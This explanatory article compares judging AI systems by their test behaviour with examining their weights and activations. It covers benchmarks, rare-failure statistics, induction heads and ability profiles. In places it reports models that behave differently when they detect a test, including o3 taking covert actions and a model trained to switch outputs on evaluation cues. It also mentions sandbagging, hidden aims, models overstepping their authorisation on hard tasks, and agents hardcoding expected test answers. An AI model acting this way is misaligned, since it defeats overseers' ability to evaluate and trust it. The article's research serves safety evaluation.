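# Judging AI Systems by Their Internal Attributes or by Their Behaviour

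## Judging an AI system by what it does or by what is inside it

People can judge an AI system by giving it inputs and observing what it does, as nearly every benchmark and safety test does, or by examining what it represents internally and which computations lead to its answers. Companies rely on such judgements when they decide whether to release a system, and some laws now require them. Testing is inexpensive and familiar, while looking inside a system is slower and needs access that outsiders rarely get. Advocates of looking inside hope to find things that a system's answers would never show. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much each kind of evidence is worth, and for which purposes.

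AI systems that behave almost identically in a safety test can work differently inside and behave very differently when conditions change. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) simulated agents that had to cross a ten-by-ten grid to a goal without stepping on lava. A cautious agent avoids the lava whatever else is on the grid. A hurried agent tries to save steps, keeping to the safe path where blue guardrails are dense and taking a risky shortcut where they are sparse. The safety test always had dense guardrails, and over 100,000 episodes the hurried agent scored slightly better, failing 0.008% of the time compared with 0.009% for the cautious agent. When Santos-Grueiro removed the guardrails half the time and left the lava as it was, the cautious agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the hurried agent in 48.381%.

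The hurried agent does well on the test only because dense guardrails are a sign of the test. This takes no cunning, because an agent that can't find its way without guardrails would have looked just as good.

Santos-Grueiro wrote these agents' rules by hand, so the simulation shows only that such a pair can exist. In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a real language model, the small Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. On new prompts, it chose the intended label every time. When these statements were reworded without changing their meaning, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped producing a valid label at all. The model had learned to switch labels in response to particular phrases.

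A milder form of the behaviour can appear without anyone planting it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions more often after researchers removed its remarks about being tested from its reasoning. Apollo, which tests frontier models for deception, ran that experiment with OpenAI. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested *evaluation awareness*. The experiments surveyed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that its effects differed in size and even direction from model to model.

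### Weights, activations and access

The systems discussed here are neural networks, which are very long chains of arithmetic. A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so a language model's activations differ between a question about cooking and one about explosives.

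Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the step like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

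Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the running total after the attention part has added its output. The attention part has several *attention heads*, each of which moves information from some tokens to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token separately. Because these contributions are added together, researchers can ask what a single head contributed to an answer and delete that contribution to see whether the answer changes.

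RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, uses *model* for the trained network, meaning its architecture and weights, and *system* for something larger built with the model. Internal evidence is nearly always about the model, while behavioural evidence can be about either. The difference matters when a product adds filters and tools to a model.

What an evaluator can learn about an AI system depends on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With *black-box access*, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but can't see weights or activations. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may allow the evaluator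 to train the model further on chosen data. *White-box access* lets the evaluator read and change all the activations, and also provides the gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators today work with black-box access.

Discussions of the subject often confuse the access an evaluator has with the evidence the evaluator uses. An evaluator who trains a model to stop refusing and then asks it dangerous questions has gone well beyond black-box access, but the evidence is still the model's answers. Similarly, the researchers in the o3 experiment needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary users don't get, but their evidence was a count of its covert actions.

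### Behavioural evaluation and internal attributes

*Behavioural evaluation* means judging a system only from its outputs on chosen inputs. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, a model is a function $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and the behavioural evaluator has a finite set of pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$. Most of the trouble comes from the set being finite, since a model can receive far more inputs than anyone will ever try.

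An *internal attribute* is a property of a model's weights or activations that someone can identify without reading it off the test score it is meant to explain. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, give a fairly clean example. They took 16 pairs of prompts in which one prompt presented the model with a real user and the other with an AI evaluator, recorded the activations, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the space of activations. They then scored fresh prompts by how far the activations lay along it. In all six models they studied, at the best layer, this score told prompts from an honesty benchmark apart from prompts by real users, with an AUROC above 0.7. (That is the chance that the score ranks a random pair of prompts the right way round; guessing gives 0.5.)

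The same models hardly ever mentioned being tested. An AI judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to prompts from the honesty benchmark, and across prompts the internal score and the judge's score were only weakly correlated, at below 0.19. An evaluator who read only the outputs would have missed the attribute. It is less certain what the attribute is, because benchmark questions also differ from real users' messages in topic and style, and the direction may partly track those differences. But Heidari and colleagues could make four of the models talk about being tested more often by pushing their activations along the direction as they wrote, so the direction has some connection with the idea of being tested.

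It is easy to mistake an ability inferred from a pattern of scores for an internal attribute. Suppose that models which do well at algebra also tend to do well at logic puzzles and planning. An analyst may give each model a level of "reasoning ability" based on these scores, and that number may be a good guide to its score on the next reasoning test. But because the number is derived from the scores, it can't serve as independent evidence about them, just as a student's grade average can't explain the student's grades. To show that the ability is an internal attribute, someone would have to find something in the network that corresponds to it.

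A behavioural disposition is what a model would do in a range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. Calling a model honest, or saying that it refuses to help with weapons, describes a disposition rather than an internal attribute. Similarly, calling a glass fragile describes what would happen if somebody dropped it, while the molecular structure that makes it fragile is the counterpart of an internal attribute. Santos-Grueiro's term "latent alignment" can mislead because it sounds like something in the network. In the formal part of the paper, an alignment hypothesis specifies how an agent acts across all possible interactions and leaves open what inside the agent produces those actions. Two models could share the disposition and have little in common inside.

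### Induction heads

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that the field often uses one name for two things, one defined by what it does and the other by how it works. Chan calls these definitions *behavioural* and *mechanistic*. For example, people can define fire by its behaviour, as the hot, orange stuff that cooks food, or by its chemistry. Chemists once wrongly thought that burning was the escape of a substance called phlogiston, but the behavioural definition still worked. A behavioural definition is easy to check and doesn't depend on a theory, but a correct mechanistic definition supports many more predictions about what the thing will do in new conditions.

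Chan's main example is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, the head makes B more likely to come next. Researchers at Anthropic worked out how this happens in very small transformers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token that came before it. A head in a later layer then finds the token whose mark matches the current token, and copies it. This mechanistic account is nearly complete for these tiny networks.

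Analysing the weights became much harder when the same group turned to larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined induction heads by what they do. They gave the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and looked for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability. They acknowledged the change in definition and that their evidence was weaker for large models.

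Chan reports often meeting people who confuse the two definitions and conclude that researchers understand the insides of large models better than they do. Variengien's follow-up, *some common confusion about induction heads*, describes how the categories overlap. Every head with the two-step mechanism also passes the behavioural test, but some heads pass the test without having the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, four heads score in the top tenth on both behavioural measures but do different jobs on ordinary sentences about who gave what to whom. Two of them write the right name into the answer, and the other two pass information to later heads. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on plain copying when the input is random tokens and no better strategy is available. Other heads depend heavily on distant context but score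 low on the test.

Later work mostly suggests that induction heads are a looser category than they first seemed. Saanum (2025) studied them in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, on inputs where the repeated token had several different successors. Some heads favoured the most recent successor, some the first, and some took account of what had come before. Olsson and colleagues made the bigger claim that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that on tasks the prompt teaches by example, deleting a different group, function-vector heads, reduced accuracy more than deleting induction heads did. This doesn't flatly contradict the claim, since Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) acknowledges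 that researchers should in principle identify induction heads by their mechanism, but still takes the shortcut of picking the 50 heads with the best scores on a behavioural proxy.

An evaluator can look inside a model and still learn only how its parts behave. The behavioural test for induction heads, for example, needs white-box access because it measures what a head attends to. The resulting score is internal evidence for someone auditing the whole model, but for someone studying the head it is a behavioural test score, with the usual weakness that the head may do something different on other inputs.

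### What it means for evidence to be more informative

Evidence is more informative about a claim if it shifts a reasonable evaluator's probability further towards the truth. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction determines how much the evidence should change the evaluator's confidence in the claim. If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the fraction is 1 and the evaluator has learned nothing about the claim, however much evidence there is.

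In the lava grid, for example, suppose an evaluator knows that an agent is either the cautious one or the hurried one, and starts at even odds. In the original test, the cautious agent succeeds 99.991% of the time and the hurried agent 99.992%, so a thousand successes in a row would barely change the odds. In the layouts where guardrails come and go, the success rates are 99.976% and 51.619%, so each success nearly doubles the odds that the agent is the cautious one. Ten in a row bring those odds to more than 700 to 1. A single failure, starting from even odds, would make the odds about 2,000 to 1 that the agent is the hurried one.

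All of that is behavioural evidence. The original test failed because of its choice of layouts, and an evaluator could have repaired it without looking inside any agent, but only if they suspected the guardrails. An evaluator who could read the hurried agent's rule would have seen the problem before running any episodes. A neural network has no written-out rule to read, and how close current methods come to recovering one is a large part of the dispute.

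It would be odd if one kind of evidence came out ahead for every claim, and at least four claims need separate treatment.

The easiest claim to establish by testing is that a *capability is present*. If a model writes a working exploit for software that is new to it, it can write exploits. The main worry is that the answer was in its training data. Internal evidence adds little to a clear success, although it might help distinguish recall from problem-solving.

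Showing that a *capability is absent* is much harder, because a model that has the capability can still fail through clumsy prompting, a trained habit of refusing, or *sandbagging* (deliberately scoring below its ability). Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce such false negatives. Barez and colleagues go further, arguing that behavioural tests can confirm only presence and that mechanistic analysis is necessary to establish absence. This is in some tension with their own account of the limits of mechanistic analysis, which often finds one pathway behind a behaviour but can't tell whether there are others. Failing to find a mechanism is also only weak evidence that none exists.

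The claim that a system *will behave well on new inputs* is the one most users care about. Looking inside can help assess it because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, one using a sound method and the other a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* says that knowing a model does the right thing for the right reason is better than merely observing that it does the right thing. It is an empirical question whether the reasons researchers can actually extract predict new behaviour better than a larger and more varied test does. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to looking inside models, call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested.

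The last claim is that a system *has no hidden aim*. Passing tests is weak evidence for this, because a model with such an aim and enough understanding of its situation would have a motive to pass. The claim also means different things under Chan's two kinds of definition. Under a behavioural definition, a model has a bad aim if it competently does harmful things once people are using it, which an evaluator can check only by waiting. Under a mechanistic definition, it has one if it represents a harmful goal internally and acts on it. An evaluator could in principle discover this beforehand, but only with better tools for finding goals in networks than existed when Chan wrote.

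### The comparison with organisms

Biologists can similarly measure an organism's traits, such as the depth of its beak, or its *fitness*, roughly its expected success at surviving and reproducing in a given environment. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared fitness with momentum and suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. Ngo observed that momentum is a useful concept that physicists can capture in a precise equation. Fitness is also useful, and biology makes little sense without it, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this was because the function is so complicated that stating it would basically require describing the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment, and not just because biologists haven't found the equation yet.

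Ngo was arguing about whether a simple theory of rational thought exists, not about auditing AI systems, but the discussion in the comments soon became relevant here. One commenter objected that fitness is perfectly definable as the expected number of descendants. Ngo agreed, and added that intelligence can be defined the same way, as expected performance on a broad suite of tasks. But such a definition specifies how to measure a property, whereas Ngo had meant a model of how it works.

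The commenter maintained that particular organisms are messy because each is a rather arbitrary one of all the organisms that could have existed, and that this doesn't rule out a good abstract theory of evolution. Ngo replied that such a theory may be true and still not help someone who wants to build a better bird. The commenter answered that engineers who want a car that doesn't explode need thermodynamics and chemistry as well as trial and error, because explosions may be too rare to detect affordably in testing.

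Both sides of that exchange bear on AI evaluation. An aggregate benchmark score estimates something close to expected performance on many tasks, as a count of offspring estimates fitness, and internal attributes are roughly analogous to traits. If Ngo is right about fitness and the analogy holds, an evaluator could know a great deal about a model's internal attributes and still do better to run the test. If AI systems are more like cars, the failures that matter most may be ones that no practical test would reveal, and understanding the mechanism would be useful even where it predicts the average score badly. It is still unclear whether AI systems are more like organisms or cars in this respect, and whether the answer is the same for all four claims.

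## What behavioural tests measure and what averages hide

Most behavioural evaluations of AI systems are benchmarks, agent tasks, red-teaming exercises or combined indices. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually a percentage. It can show that a model is able to answer questions of a certain kind, and it makes models easy to compare because they all face the same items. The percentage depends heavily on which items the designers include. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard academic questions, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. A model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics alone therefore gains about four points overall.

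In an *agent task*, the model works towards a goal over many steps, for instance by editing and running code, and the evaluator checks the outcome. The model acts through a *harness*, the software that passes it information and carries out its commands. A success is good evidence that the whole system can do the task, but it is less clear how much the model contributed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In RUSI's terms, both scores are for systems built around the same model.

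*Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. One success shows that the system can misbehave in that way. But the success rate is a poor estimate of how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use, because testers pick inputs that are likely to cause trouble. If they find nothing, the system may be safe, or they may have lacked skill or time.

A *combined index* merges many benchmarks into one scale. It is useful for roughly ranking models and tracking progress over years, but much less useful for deciding whether a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index. These tasks come from one employer, but any employer choosing a model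 similarly needs to know whether it can do particular jobs.

### The aggregate score as a sample mean

An *aggregate score* is one number that averages results over many test items. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the model handles input $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score on $n$ items is then

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)$$

If the items are a random sample from a population of inputs, $\bar{s}$ estimates $p$, the model's chance of success on a new input from that population. The standard error of $\bar{s}$, the typical size of the sampling error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 90% on 1,000 items, that is about one percentage point.

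The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task are often far from independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. Treating the 512 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, while the variation from rerunning the same tasks was about 1 point.

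This helps someone who wants to compare two versions of an agent on those 128 tasks. It helps little in predicting the agent's success on new tasks of the same kind, because the repeats add little information about other tasks. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a standard error of about 3 points for that purpose.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Safety testers often look for failures that ought to be rare, and they may not see any. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate that survives is given by

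$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and a system with that rate would fail about 1,000 times a day if it handled a million requests daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, so some researchers hope to estimate rare failures from a model's internals instead.

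OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports such a result, from a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Even a small test could establish that this is an improvement, since a model that overreached 48% of the time would complete ten independent trials without overreaching only about once in 700 attempts. Showing that overreach has become rare takes many more trials. A hundred trials without overreach would still be consistent with a rate of 3%, and a thousand with a rate of 0.3%.

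The bound weakens if the trials resemble one another. Suppose a tester reaches 3,000 trials by writing 100 scenarios and wording each in 30 ways. If the model treats a scenario the same way however it is worded, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

The bound also covers only inputs like those tested. In Santos-Grueiro's lava grid, another million episodes with dense guardrails would have given a more precise estimate of the hurried agent's tiny failure rate, but no evidence of how it behaves without guardrails. Test results may also fail to show how a model behaves in use if it can tell that it is being tested, even if the test inputs look realistic.

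### Two models that score 90%

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of which require reading a table. Model A fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the question. Model B fails every table question and gets everything else right. Both score 90%. If half of users' questions then require reading a table, model A still gets 90% right, but model B gets 50%.

With $a_k$ for a model's accuracy on items of type $k$, and $w_k$ for the share of items that are of that type, the score is

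$$\bar{s} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

The test's designers choose the weights $w_k$, which differ from the weights in users' own mix of items. To recompute the score for any other mix, an evaluator needs the separate accuracies, not just the total.

It isn't obvious which model is better. Someone who knows about model B's weakness can send table questions elsewhere and get perfect results on the rest, whereas model A's mistakes can't be predicted. But if A's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to at least 97%, while the same method doesn't improve B's accuracy.

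*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison between two self-driving cars. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The cars could have the same success rate and still call for different decisions about where to allow them. The paper also gives the example of a car that completes 62.5% of its journeys safely, and breaks down its results by visibility and by how straight the road is. The 62.5% average could be badly wrong both for a passenger setting out on a clear, straight road and for one setting out into fog on a winding road.

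The same paper explains how a score can rise while the agent's ability stays the same. An agent might reach its reward in half of 100 navigation trials. If the tester adds 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent, and it gets all of these right, its score rises to 95%, though it is no better at finding its way.

Burnell, Burden and colleagues also looked for such patterns in real results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. They examined 68 agents on 99 simple tasks that involved fetching a reward in an open arena, and sorted the tasks by the reward's size and distance. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes were scattered across all sizes and distances. But Sparklemotion did better when the reward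 was on its left than on its right, which shouldn't matter. Failures that look random may depend on a feature nobody has checked, and that could be true of model A as well.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argued generally against reporting only aggregate results. One system they cite classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Another was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, yet missed several cancers that all six had found. Those missed cancers are a reason to use the system alongside radiologists, although its average performance would suggest replacing them.

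They want researchers to break down results by features likely to affect performance and to publish the result for every item. A survey they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

Finer reporting is harder than it may seem, because somebody has to label the items and the groups can become too small to give reliable scores. If an evaluator splits 1,000 items into 50 equal groups, each has 20 items, a score of 90% in one group has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and a few groups will look bad by luck. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues recommend using larger and more varied tests, choosing the important features in advance, and correcting for the number of comparisons. These steps won't catch a weakness on a feature that nobody thought to label, but publishing every result lets others look for it later.

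*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that current models with similar overall scores can differ substantially in their strengths and weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. Even as overall scores rose, the best accuracy on counting was only 27.5%.

### Right once and right every time

Averaging over attempts can hide as much as averaging over types of question. If models A and B from the example above had to answer each item correctly four times in a row, A would succeed on about 66% of items and B on 90%. Judged only by their single-attempt scores, they would seem equally reliable.

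Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models for this kind of reliability on questions that are easy for people. For example, models had to say how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and given four chances they solved every family at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

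The gap between the ceiling and the consistent score was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least reliable. This gap includes two kinds of failure. A model may answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, or it may always fail one variant while passing the other three. The first resembles model A and the second model B. Someone deciding whether repeated attempts would help needs to know which kind of failure is occurring.

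Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers on this test of easy questions involved visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions where a failure would look absurd. The exam is therefore harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The selection matters less for the comparison between being right once and being right consistently, because both scores come from the same questions.

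Consistent accuracy is still a purely behavioural measure, averaged over test items. Kelly and colleagues learned something new by changing how they counted, without looking inside any model.

### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark score is also misleading if the model has seen the questions before. This is called *contamination*, and it usually happens because the test items were in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of fresh questions and has memorised the answers to a third of the test. It will get that third right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 80%. A larger sample from the same contaminated test would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 10 points too high.

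The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, that test questions seem to end up in training data rather frequently. Removing exact copies wouldn't entirely solve the problem, since a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions and answers. Test designers can guard against this by writing new questions and keeping most of them private. Kelly and colleagues did so for their exam, making only about 20% of the prompts public.

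*Saturation* means that models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly tell them apart. Humanity's Last Exam was a response to saturation. Models had passed 90% on popular benchmarks, which limited what those tests could measure (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). In January 2026 the best score on the new exam was 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney article. The article attributes the improvement up to then to models getting better at the kinds of questions the exam contains, and describes the exam as a target to optimise against.

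This explanation is partly right, since developers do work towards well-known tests, but it can't account for all of the progress since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It could not have memorised the solutions to those problems, because nobody had solved them before. The high score reflects a real ability, even though it is now of little use for ranking the best models. Two models that score 98% and 99% on a 1,000-item test differ by ten answers, and errors in the answer key could account for much of that difference.

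A saturated test can become informative again if it is scored differently. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models score within about two points of each other on a single try, but their consistent accuracy ranges from 80.5% to 92.4%.

### Tests made for people

Some researchers want evaluators to stop giving AI systems intelligence, personality and professional tests designed for people. Psychologists calibrate these tests on people, and a score is informative partly because of what else tends to be true of people who get it. A person who solves Olympiad mathematics problems almost certainly has ordinary common sense about numbers, but an AI system may have learned to solve them so differently that it lacks this common sense.

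Mitchell shares much of this worry, and recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they can't assume their subjects have adult human abilities either. One method is to vary the test in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogy puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT-3 and later GPT models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a different order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, but the models did substantially worse.

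In later work, Mitchell's group asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer.

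Dropping human tests altogether seems to go too far. If a model passes a medical exam, it can answer those questions, and that may be all a user needs to know. Problems arise when people treat the pass as evidence that the model can practise medicine. Researchers can test whether exam scores predict that ability in AI systems.

### Behavioural tests without averages

Most of the complaints so far are about averages or badly chosen questions, and an evaluator can fix both without looking inside the model. Whether to average results is a separate choice from whether to observe behaviour or internals, and an average can hide things in internal evidence too. For example, Heidari and colleagues' AUROC above 0.7 summarises how well an internal direction separates two sets of prompts, but doesn't show which prompts are misclassified.

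Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, shows how much careful behavioural testing can reveal. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic questions, and a 1904 investigation concluded that the ability was genuine. As Mitchell recounts, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst worked out that Hans was watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop. He did this without examining the horse's brain, which probably would not have helped him in 1907.

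Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, want researchers to study AI agents in a similar way. They argue that researchers can't tell from an agent's results alone how it got them. Two agents might both get a program to pass every test, one by solving the underlying problem and the other by writing in the expected answers for the cases that had failed. An evaluator could often tell them apart by examining the size and structure of their edits.

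Their definition is more precise than the usual complaint about scores. Let $\pi$ be an agent's policy, which determines how it acts in each situation, $M(\pi)$ its score, and $\phi(\pi)$ a property that matters to the evaluator, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if there are two policies with

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test adds a measurement $B$, based on the agent's sequences of actions. If two agents differ in the property, $B$ must differ between them.

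For the two models that score 90%, $\phi$ could be the ability to read tables, and $B$ the accuracy on table questions alone.

Cherep and colleagues also point to cases outside language models, including a 2023 study in which very simple controllers that ignored their sensors were competitive with learned controllers at making simulated robots walk. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple ones kept working.

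The requirement on $B$ is demanding because it covers every such pair of agents, while an evaluator sees only a finite number of action sequences. In the lava grid, a measurement that separates the cautious and hurried agents when guardrails are dense might not predict what happens when guardrails are scarce. Cherep and colleagues' answer is to build environments in which evaluators can change one detail at a time. In earlier work, some of them intercepted the web pages that shopping agents saw and altered prices, ratings and persuasive messages. The agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these. Such experiments provide causal evidence about what drives an agent's choices without requiring access to weights or activations, but the evaluator still has to think of the right detail to change.

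They regard research on models' internals as complementary to behavioural testing. They think it can support strong claims about causes within a model, but that its findings are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They suggest that behavioural tests could find a pattern and internal analysis could then explain it. If a problem never shows up in a test, internal analysis would need to find it first.

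### Ability profiles

The most developed alternative to the average predicts a model's success on each item separately. To do this, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, first wrote 18 scales for rating what an item demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and complications such as the volume of work. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without their knowledge might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

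GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample, and their consensus had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from distorting the result, the researchers estimated success at each level using only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. The 18 abilities form the model's *ability profile*.

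The profile explains some results that look contradictory. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account by one of the organisations involved, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. The scales also show that some tests measure something other than their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

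For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. The classifier uses the question's 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

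| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Model's average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success, and so can't rank one above another. On familiar tasks, demand ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model, though they are far cheaper and easier to interpret. They predict better on new benchmarks, where an evaluator most needs a prediction. *ADeLe* reports a more impressive 88% or so accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That is suspiciously close to the 2025 paper's AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. An AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions,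 and on new benchmarks the two models' AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

Predictions were worse for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need to extend well beyond 5 to describe them usefully. Others have used the ratings to choose smaller test sets that cost less to run (*Scales++*, 2025).

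An ability profile is behavioural evidence because it comes entirely from a model's outputs and properties of the questions. It describes what a model can do, but not what it tends to do. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for propensities and values. Rating how much incentive a situation gives a model to deceive someone is probably harder than rating how much chemistry a question requires, and a model could hide a tendency to deceive by distorting the results its profile depends on.

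## How internal attributes are identified and checked

Researchers have four main ways to find an internal attribute and check what it does. They can train a probe, decompose activations with a sparse autoencoder, swap activations between two runs, or steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. For example, they can use each method to study whether a model that reads "The capital of France is Rome" represents the statement as false.

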